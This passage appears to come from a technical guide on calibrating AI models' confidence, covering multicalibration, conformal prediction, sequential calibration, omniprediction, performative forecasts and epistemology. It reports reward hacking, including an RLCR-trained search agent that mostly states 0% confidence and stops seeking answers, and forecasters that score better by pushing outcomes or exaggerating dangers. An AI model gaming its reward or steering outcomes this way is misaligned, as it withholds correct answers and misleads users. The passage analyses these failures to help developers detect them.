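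Multicalibration rules this out. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness between groups. For every group S on a chosen list, and every confidence c, it requires

P(right | confidence = c, question in S) ≈ c

The groups can overlap, so the list might include Welsh questions, questions about children, and Welsh questions about children.

To achieve this, a developer looks for a group and a confidence level with a large gap and moves those confidences to the measured accuracy. She then repeats the search, because correcting one group can miscalibrate another that overlaps with it. The process must end because each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of answers affected times the square of the gap. In the example, each of the four corrections affects a quarter of the answers and removes a 20-point gap. Each therefore lowers the score by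 0.01, and together they lower it from 0.21 to 0.17. The corrected model also discriminates better, because it now uses the language of the question as a clue.

The main difficulty is collecting enough graded answers. A standard error of 2 points at 80% confidence takes 400 answers, so twenty separate groups with ten confidence levels each would need about 80,000, although overlapping groups can share some of them. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, about ten of these 200 combinations would look wrong by chance at the 5% significance level, so the developer should confirm each gap on fresh answers before correcting it. A simpler test, which needs fewer answers, compares only the average confidence and average accuracy of each group. It would catch the Welsh problem (50% against 30%), but it would miss a group whose overconfidence at high levels is cancelled out by underconfidence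 at low ones.

Multicalibration also protects only the groups on the list. If nobody thought to include Welsh, the model would pass.

### Unfamiliar questions

Users will also ask questions unlike any in the test. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a study from Google, examined this problem in image classifiers by blurring and distorting photographs in 16 ways at five strengths. It also scrambled some of the information in a set of online advertising data. The table shows the ECE for an ordinary network, the same network after temperature scaling, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten networks.

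| | Photographs, median | Photographs, upper quartile | Advertising, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.113 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.100 |

With every method, calibration got worse as distortion increased. Temperature scaling bases its correction on familiar cases, and it made the network's calibration worse on the advertising data. The ensemble performed best on distorted photographs, with five networks giving most of the benefit, but it didn't help on the advertising data.

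Language models have this problem too. RLCR's calibration error, for instance, was about seven times as high on unfamiliar tasks as on HotpotQA. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found a more extreme case when it tested six models on guessing which answer a teenager had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong. Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, but the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was only 0.12. DeepSeek V4 stated a confidence of about 88% nearly every time. Overall, the stated confidence predicted which model had answered far better than it predicted whether the answer was right. One small study of a task that few people need is weak evidence about these models' confidence in general, but it does show that a recent, capable model can state plausible figures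 that carry almost no information about whether its answer is right.

A developer can't test every kind of question in advance. She can hold back whole topics from training, rather than random questions, and keep grading a random sample of real answers once people are using the model.

### Agents that use tools

An agent's confidence can also depend on the tools it uses, which adds another source of error. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups: with no tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The comparison covered only questions the model got wrong in all three set-ups, and the table gives its average confidence in those answers.

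| | No tools | Prompted to use a tool | Trained to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search: HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Code: MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a web search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, and the agent becomes more confident simply because it has searched.

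That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical, and the two kinds of training also differed. Running code also doesn't make an agent well calibrated. An average confidence of 87% in answers that are all wrong is still far too high, and on AIME 2024 the trained agent's ECE was about 0.69. A more direct test would keep the question fixed and replace the search results with irrelevant pages. If the agent's confidence doesn't fall, then it doesn't depend on whether the results are relevant.

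They then trained search agents for calibration as well as accuracy. The table shows the small model's results on Natural Questions.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correctness | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Larger reward for correctness | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

RLCR is clearly the best on calibration and discrimination, but the agent ended up with half as many right answers. Its Brier score was also 0.09, and all four figures fit an agent that always stated either 0% or 100% and was wrong every time it stated 0%. In that case, it stated 0% on about 69% of the questions. RLCR gives no reward for an answer at 0% confidence, whether right or wrong, so an agent that habitually states 0% has no incentive to look for the right answer. The reward in the last row avoids this problem because it always gives at least 1 point for a right answer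 and never more than 0 for a wrong one.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, RLCR reached 65.2% accuracy on Natural Questions, compared with 61.1% for the correctness reward. On unfamiliar questions, accuracy fell from 40.7% to 24.4%, while the ECE improved from 0.44 to 0.05. A developer therefore has to compare both accuracy and calibration on familiar and new questions.

### What the model has learned

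If a model's confidence is good on a test, the model may have learned which subjects it is good at, or it may only have learned to notice when it would keep giving the same answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to tell these apart in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*.

Ten small open models were trained to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, with whole topics held back for testing. The correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of training, because the earlier predictions were written by the models, while the later ones came from a probe of their internal state.

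Yax and colleagues also measured how consistent each answer was. For a question with M options, to which the model gives probabilities p_i,

consistency = 1 + (Σ p_i ln p_i) / ln M

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the trained confidence followed accuracy. In Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On unfamiliar medical topics, it followed consistency more closely, with correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.94 for consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also shifted from following accuracy to following consistency when they were given medical questions.

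The timing is consistent with this. On the academic and medical questions, the models learned early in training to base their confidence on consistency. Later they learned how well they did on individual training questions, but that knowledge didn't extend to new topics.

Confidence based on consistency can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Suppose the model gives a probability of 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't depend on which option is correct. The confidence must therefore also be the same, although the model's accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B was very overconfident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected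 from random guessing.

Such a model can still be calibrated on average if, for example, 90% of its highly consistent answers are right and it gives them all 90% confidence. On a subject where it has absorbed a common misconception, perhaps only 60% of its highly consistent answers are right, but its confidence stays at 90% because they are just as consistent. This may partly explain why calibration breaks down on unfamiliar questions.

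Repeated sampling has the same weakness. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each trivia question. All three supported the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another model's eight. These numbers are small, but they agree with Ding's much larger study of gpt-4.1, where consistent answers to hard science questions were often wrong.

How far the result of Yax and colleagues extends to larger models is unclear. Their models answered without any reasoning, and working through a problem might reveal some mistakes that a quick answer repeats. There is a hint of this limit in the trivia study too, where stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, so it must have contained something more. (Agreement among so few samples is a crude measure, however.)

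The developer can check her own model by collecting questions on which its repeated answers agree, grading those answers against a source outside the model, and computing the AUROC of its confidence on those questions alone. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones when the answers agree, and more samples from the same model won't help either. She then needs a second source of evidence, such as a reference work, an expert or a program that checks the answer.

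### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A bin is off by less than two standard errors | Chance | Grade more answers at that confidence |
| The ECE changes with the number of bins | Too few answers, or confidences close to a boundary | Compute the smooth calibration error and bootstrap it |
| The ECE improves but accuracy drops | The model gives up on questions it could answer | Compare accuracy with a correctness-only model, by difficulty |
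| The ECE and the Brier score are almost equal | Nearly all confidences are 0% or 100% | Count the different confidences and read the answers at 0% |
| Overall calibration is good, but one group is far off | Errors cancel between groups | Confirm the gap on fresh answers, then correct that group |
| Average confidence stays the same on harder or newer questions | The model states a habitual figure | Measure the AUROC on those questions alone |
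| Confidence rises after a search, even for wrong answers | The agent treats any search result as support | Replace the results with irrelevant pages |
| Repeated answers agree but are often wrong | Confidence follows consistency | Grade the consistent answers against an outside source |

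## How much of the rule can be fixed before training

Tests after training find problems only once they are expensive to fix. A developer might prefer to guarantee something in advance, such as an error rate that will hold whatever the model learns. Such guarantees exist, but most hold only on average over many cases, and some fail when people act on the system's output.

### A promised error rate

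Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one. The developer decides beforehand how often the set may miss the right answer, for example 10% of the time. The common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), a paper on planning radiotherapy, sets out the procedure. For multiple-choice questions, it could look like this:

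1. Hold back 99 labelled questions that the model didn't train on.
2. Score each question by how badly the model did, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new question, give every option that would score 0.85 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model assigns probabilities of 60%, 20%, 12% and 8% to four options, the set contains the first two. Levi's rule also dropped options below a cut-off, but his cut-off depended on how bold the person was, while this one comes from the held-back questions.

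The promise follows from a simple counting argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. With n held-back questions and a permitted miss rate of α, the developer uses the score at place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With a 10% miss rate and fewer than nine questions, that place doesn't exist, so the set has to include every option. (*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) builds this into the formula by adding an infinite score to the list.)

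The model doesn't have to be calibrated. If it often gives the right option a very low probability, the cut-off drops and the sets get larger, but they still leave out the right option only 10% of the time. This guarantee doesn't ensure that the sets are useful, since a system that listed every option nine times in ten, and none the rest of the time, would also meet it.

The counting argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), they only need to be exchangeable given the training data. *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021), which applies the method to the Italian gas market, warns that data that drift or depend on earlier values are generally not exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't directly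 apply to them.

Even when the assumption holds, the 10% is an average over many possible selections of held-back questions. With 99 questions, the real miss rate typically differs from 10% by about 3 points, and with 999 by about 1 point. The 10% is also an average over new questions, so if half of them are in English and half in Welsh, the answer sets could miss the correct answer 2% of the time in English and 18% in Welsh. The developer can fix this by running the procedure separately for each language, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can do the same for every individual case without assumptions about the data. For numerical answers, a method that kept the miss rate to at most 10% in every case would need intervals of infinite average length.

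When new cases stop resembling old ones, the developer can adjust the sets as results come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, treat the miss rate used in the formula as a setting that changes after every case:

new α = old α + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of each change to α. With γ at 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out only if one set in ten misses. Since α can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the overall miss rate must approach 10%, whatever the data. If α starts at 0.1, the miss rate differs from 10% by at most 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000.

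This version must be given the right answer after every case, and its guarantee holds only over the long run. After a sudden change, the system could miss the right answer many times in a row and then make up for it with sets too large to be useful.

### Calibration on every possible sequence

Conformal prediction limits how often a set of answers leaves out the correct one. Statisticians have also asked whether a rule for stating probabilities can guarantee calibration in advance. In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid showed that a coherent Bayesian must expect to be calibrated. Suppose a forecaster starts with some probabilities and updates them correctly as each day's weather comes in. Whenever she says 30%, she thinks rain has a 30% chance, given everything she has seen so far. By a version of the law of large numbers, she must then be certain that in the long run it will rain on about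 30% of the days for which she says 30%.

A coherent forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated doesn't guarantee that she will be, because it depends on her own starting probabilities. If she is convinced that a coin is fair, she will say 50% before every toss, even if it lands heads 70% of the time, which she was certain wouldn't happen. Dawid thought his result damaged the theory of coherence, because it leaves a coherent forecaster no room to doubt her own calibration.

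David Oakes showed in 1985 that no fixed rule, meaning one that always gives the same forecast after the same history, can guarantee calibration on every sequence of outcomes. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, for example, then it always rains on days with a forecast of 40% and never on days with a forecast of 70%. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, whatever the rule. Anyone who knows the rule can work out its forecasts in advance and write down a sequence on which it fails, so the weather doesn't need to react to the forecasts.

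In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided this problem by picking the forecast partly at random. An opponent who controls the weather may know the forecasting rule and the whole history, but must choose rain or sunshine without seeing that day's random draw.

To use the randomness, the forecaster can record, for each possible forecast, how many more rainy days there were than she predicted. She adds the squares of these numbers to get her total error. Suppose there were 8 more rainy days than predicted when she said 40% and 4 fewer when she said 50%. The table shows how the total changes after one more day.

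| Next forecast | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +9.96 | −6.24 |
| 50% | −3.75 | +4.25 |
| 40% with probability 1/3, otherwise 50% | +0.82 on average | +0.75 on average |

The opponent can raise the total by 9.96 or 4.25 if he knows which forecast is coming, but by less than 1 on average against the random mixture. If one of the forecaster's forecasts has a perfectly balanced record, she can use that one. Otherwise she can always find such a pair of neighbouring forecasts, because there can't be too few rainy days when she said 0% or too many when she said 100%, so somewhere in between the record changes from too many to too few.

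With m possible forecasts over T days, the total calibration error from this method (the ECE multiplied by T) is of the order of √(mT), plus T/m for the gaps between neighbouring forecasts. The best m is about T^(1/3), which gives a total error of about T^(2/3). Over a million days, that means about 100 possible forecasts and an average error of about one percentage point, ignoring constant factors. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) credits this approach to a 1999 paper by Foster.

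In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, Dai and Fishelson (2026) summarise Sergiu Hart's shorter proof of the same rate. If the forecaster knew the opponent's chance of rain for each day, she could keep her error low by forecasting that figure. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that if she has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent, she also has one random strategy that works against all of them. This proves that the strategy exists, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to compute it.

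The best known exponent remained 2/3 for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). Dai and Fishelson give the first explicit figure, about 0.6629. Over a million days, this reduces the bound by only about 5%, again ignoring constants. No method can get the exponent below about 0.5439, and where the best possible exponent lies between these two figures is still unknown.

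Oakes's result also depends on using a strict measure such as the ECE. In the place where it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, a forecaster who alternated between 49.9% and 50.1% would have an ECE of about 0.5, although moving each forecast a tenth of a percentage point, to 50%, would make them perfectly calibrated. If error is instead measured as the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated forecasts, a rule without randomness can succeed. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, cite one that keeps the total distance below 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T days, or at most about two percentage points a day on average over 10,000 days. They prove that no forecaster can guarantee a total that grows more slowly than √T, either for this distance or for the smooth calibration error.

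None of these forecasters has to know anything about the weather, because they look only at their own records. If it rains every second day, a forecast of 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, but it is as uninformative as Model A's constant 60%. So passing a calibration test doesn't show that a forecaster understands what she is forecasting. The guarantee still protects users from forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. To show knowledge, the forecaster also has to separate rainy days from dry ones, and no rule can guarantee that in advance for every possible sequence.

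### Users whose costs are unknown

A developer often trains a model before she knows who will use it. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes the advantage of separating prediction from decision, which is that one predictor can serve many people with different costs. *Omnipredictors* (2021) turns this into a formal guarantee. The developer chooses a class of penalties that users might have and a set of benchmark rules for making decisions. For every penalty in the class, a user who responds in the best way to the predictor's probabilities must do nearly as well as with the best benchmark rule:

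average loss with the predictor ≤ average loss with the best benchmark rule + ε

Calibration alone isn't enough to serve users with different thresholds. Suppose Model A answers 500 questions about common drugs and 500 about rare ones, and gets 90% of the first group right and 30% of the second. If it reports 60% confidence in every answer, it is calibrated overall. A pharmacist with a 75% threshold, who gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 3 for a wrong one, would decline every answer and score 0. If she instead trusted only the answers about common drugs, she would score 450 − 3 × 50 = 300. An omnipredictor with that rule among its benchmarks has to give her about 300 as well, and has to do the equivalent for users with other thresholds.

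The original method used multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes a method that uses two weaker conditions instead. The predictor must be calibrated overall, and its errors must be uncorrelated with the benchmark rules, a condition called multiaccuracy. Model A fails the second condition because it is 30 points too low on common drugs and 30 points too high on rare ones. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) covers predictors that don't use randomness, so two people who ask the same question get the same probability.

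Almost any developer can use one simple form of omniprediction. Pool Adjacent Violators, a method from 1955, sorts answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. Suppose three groups of equal size have confidences of 60%, 70% and 80%, but 55%, 75% and 65% of their answers are right. The method relabels the first group as 55% and merges the other two at 70%. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves that the result is competitive with any relabelling that never reverses the order of the confidences, whichever proper scoring rule is used. A developer who only wants to relabel can therefore put off choosing between the Brier score and the log loss, though she still has to choose when she trains the model itself.

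Sometimes no single probability can serve all users. Suppose the chance of rain is 20% in some months and 60% in others, and the forecaster can't tell which kind of month it is. Two farmers each want to limit their losses in whichever kind of month is worse for them. One can cover her hay for 0.5, or leave it uncovered and lose 1 if it rains. The other can water his field for 0.5, or leave it unwatered and lose 1 if it stays dry.

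In a wet month, the average loss from leaving the hay out is 0.6, so the first farmer should cover it. In a dry month, the average loss from leaving the field unwatered is 0.8, so the second farmer should water it. Given a single forecast, the first farmer covers her hay only if the forecast is above 50%, and the second waters his field only if it is below 50%, so no single forecast can lead both to the right decision. Given a forecast of "between 20% and 60%", both farmers make the right decision.

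In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) develop a theory of such imprecise forecasts and conclude that they may be necessary when the user's loss is unknown. They also find that the best-scoring imprecise forecast need not be calibrated, so a developer would have to choose between the best score and calibration. Their theory assumes that users care about the worst case. If both kinds of month are equally common and the farmers care only about their average losses, a forecast of 40% is all they need.

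### Forecasts that change the outcome

The usual form of omniprediction assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes, but they often do. A forecast of a bank run can lead customers to withdraw their money, and a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to stay at home.

Suppose a forecast of q gives an event a chance of 0.2 + 0.7q. The forecast is self-consistent if it matches the chance that it produces:

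q = 0.2 + 0.7q, so q = 2/3

For a forecaster who wants the best Brier score, the expected penalty is

(0.2 + 0.7q)(1 − q)² + (0.8 − 0.7q)q² = 0.2 + 0.3q − 0.4q²

| Forecast | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 33% | 43% | 0.256 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.222 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

A forecast of 100% scores best, even though the chance is then only 90%. The honest forecast scores worse than either extreme. Under the log loss, the best forecast is about 96%, which makes the chance 87%. Both rules are strictly proper, but that property assumes that the forecaster can't change the outcome. As with confidence reward hacking, the forecaster scores better by making the outcome easier to predict. Chan (2022) warned in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper rules can reward this kind of manipulation.

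Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at 0% or 100%. Weaker influence doesn't necessarily make the problem small. If the slope in the example is 0.3 instead of 0.7 and the self-consistent forecast is still 2/3, a forecast of 79% gets the best Brier score, but the real chance is then 70%.

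For yes-or-no events, a specially built scoring rule can make the dishonesty as small as the developer likes. But the penalties under that rule vary enormously, and a forecaster might lose almost nothing for a mistake near 50% and a great deal for the same mistake near 67%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small.

A better solution is to change what the developer optimises. She can measure how often the event happens under the current forecast, treat that frequency as fixed while she updates the forecast, and repeat. Starting from 50%, the forecast in the example rises to 55%, 58.5% and 61%, and eventually settles at 66.7%. Training on recorded outcomes can work this way. Reinforcement learning that rewards each forecast according to the outcome it produces would instead push the forecast towards 100%. A developer who trains on live events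 should therefore check whether anyone acts on the model's forecasts.

There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a bank run matches the forecast at 10%, 60% and 90%. The Brier score rates 10% and 90% equally, although the bank's customers would much prefer 10%. All three forecasts would be honest, so the developer would have to decide whether the model may consider the consequences when choosing between them.

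In other cases, no forecast is self-consistent. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of forecasting Covid-19 cases. If the forecast is high, policy makers introduce social distancing, which prevents the cases. If it is low, they do nothing, and cases rise. This has the same structure as Oakes's weather. The forecaster can avoid the problem by making two forecasts, one with distancing and one without it.

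Ordinary proper scores can still fail to reward honesty here, because the forecaster is scored only on the policy that is tried. She might exaggerate the danger of one policy to steer people towards another whose results are easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues show that tying the score to the decision maker's interests in the right way avoids this.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) uses methods derived from Foster and Vohra's to prove that a developer can always find a random rule that passes a chosen list of calibration tests, even when its forecasts influence the outcomes. But Perdomo also shows that such a rule may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if every forecast is self-fulfilling, a forecaster who says 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but has the worst Brier score of any calibrated forecaster.

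### The best rule to adopt and the best rule to follow

Developers choose rules by how well they work over many cases. Epistemologists, who study what people ought to believe, ask whether the best rule to adopt is also the best one to follow in each case.

*An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield, 2018) describes a pilot, Aisha, who wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her instruments support 99% confidence that she does, and she correctly draws that conclusion from them. Then she realises that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude reach the right conclusion only half the time. Calibrationists think that her confidence should drop to 50%, while steadfasters think that it should stay at 99% because her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in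 the tank.

The calibrationist answer treats Aisha as a measuring instrument. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White asks whether people should trust their own judgement the way they trust a thermometer, as far as its record justifies. If so, a person who disagrees with someone equally reliable has no good reason to favour her own view.

Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, points out that calibrationism needs an extra condition. Without it, Aisha could argue that her calculation shows enough fuel, so this must be one of the times when a pilot gets it right. Calibrationists block this argument by requiring her to estimate her reliability without relying on the reasoning in question.

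Schoenfield then asks whether the resulting confidence should go to the conclusion the person reached or the one her evidence really supports. In the first version, she can misread her evidence badly and still count as rational, as long as her confidence matches her record. In the second, a person who is 60% reliable and has misread the evidence should have 60% confidence in the opposite of what she concluded, which is strange advice for someone who can't see her mistake. Relabelling a model's confidences follows the first version, because it matches them to the model's record.

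In a later paper, Schoenfield explains why both sides in Aisha's case seem right. Judged by the Brier score, steadfasting is the better plan to follow, but calibrating is the better plan to make, because a pilot who plans to believe what her evidence supports may fail to do so.

| Plan | If she follows it perfectly | If she makes it and reasons as pilots do at that altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Have 99% confidence in what the evidence supports | 0.01 | 0.49 |
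| Have 50% confidence | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second column is the relevant one for a developer, because she chooses a training method and the model then does whatever it has learned, including its mistakes. An instruction such as "be as confident as the evidence justifies" would be perfect if the model could follow it, but she has to judge the instruction by what the model does when it tries.

A good policy can still give a bad result in a particular case. In 2014 work on the same debate, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes between a good policy and the right response to the evidence. Suppose Aisha's reasoning was never impaired. If she lowers her confidence to 50% and turns back, she follows a sensible policy but gives up a conclusion that her evidence strongly supported. Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that the policy's merits make 50% the right level of confidence for her to have.

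Adding exceptions to the policy doesn't solve the problem, because Aisha could also have reason to doubt that she is applying them correctly. The same is true of a threshold for declining. When Model B declines at 30% confidence, it withholds 150 right answers. The threshold can still be right, but its overall success doesn't help the people who needed those answers.

Selim Berker raised a more basic objection in 2013. If the aim is to have as many true beliefs and as few false ones as possible, accepting one false belief can serve that aim when it leads to many true ones. Hilary Greaves gave an example the same year. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, while ten more children wait in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that the child isn't there, all ten will come out.

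Emily's total Brier penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 if she believes what she sees, but only 1 if she denies it, all from that one false belief. A rule that minimises her total penalty therefore requires her to deny what she sees. Berker thinks this is a mistake about justification, because true beliefs about other things can't justify a false belief about this one. Many critics of utilitarianism similarly argue that benefits to some people can't justify harming another.

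One reply is to judge general policies instead of single beliefs. Berker answers with the example of someone who believes that no number is prime. She is right for about 92% of the numbers below one million, but that doesn't justify her belief that 7 isn't prime. The example is less damaging to a view about degrees of confidence. Someone who knows only that a number is below one million can reasonably be 92% confident that it isn't prime, but not once she sees that the number is 7. A proper scoring rule would give a better score to someone who used that information.

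Another reply is to hold the facts fixed while judging each belief, as in the solution for forecasts that change outcomes. If Emily denies that the child is there, she can improve her score by correcting that belief with everything else held fixed. Her only stable position is to believe what she sees and give each of the other children a 50% chance. This rules out the trade in Greaves's example. The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr goes further, arguing that accuracy-based epistemology should give up judging beliefs by their consequences.

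Neither reply removes such trades from training. A model uses the same weights to answer every question, so an update that corrects many answers may make a few others wrong. A developer can accept this more easily than Berker can, because she is choosing a useful system and doesn't have to claim that each of its answers is justified. She can also rule out some trades beforehand by requiring multicalibration.
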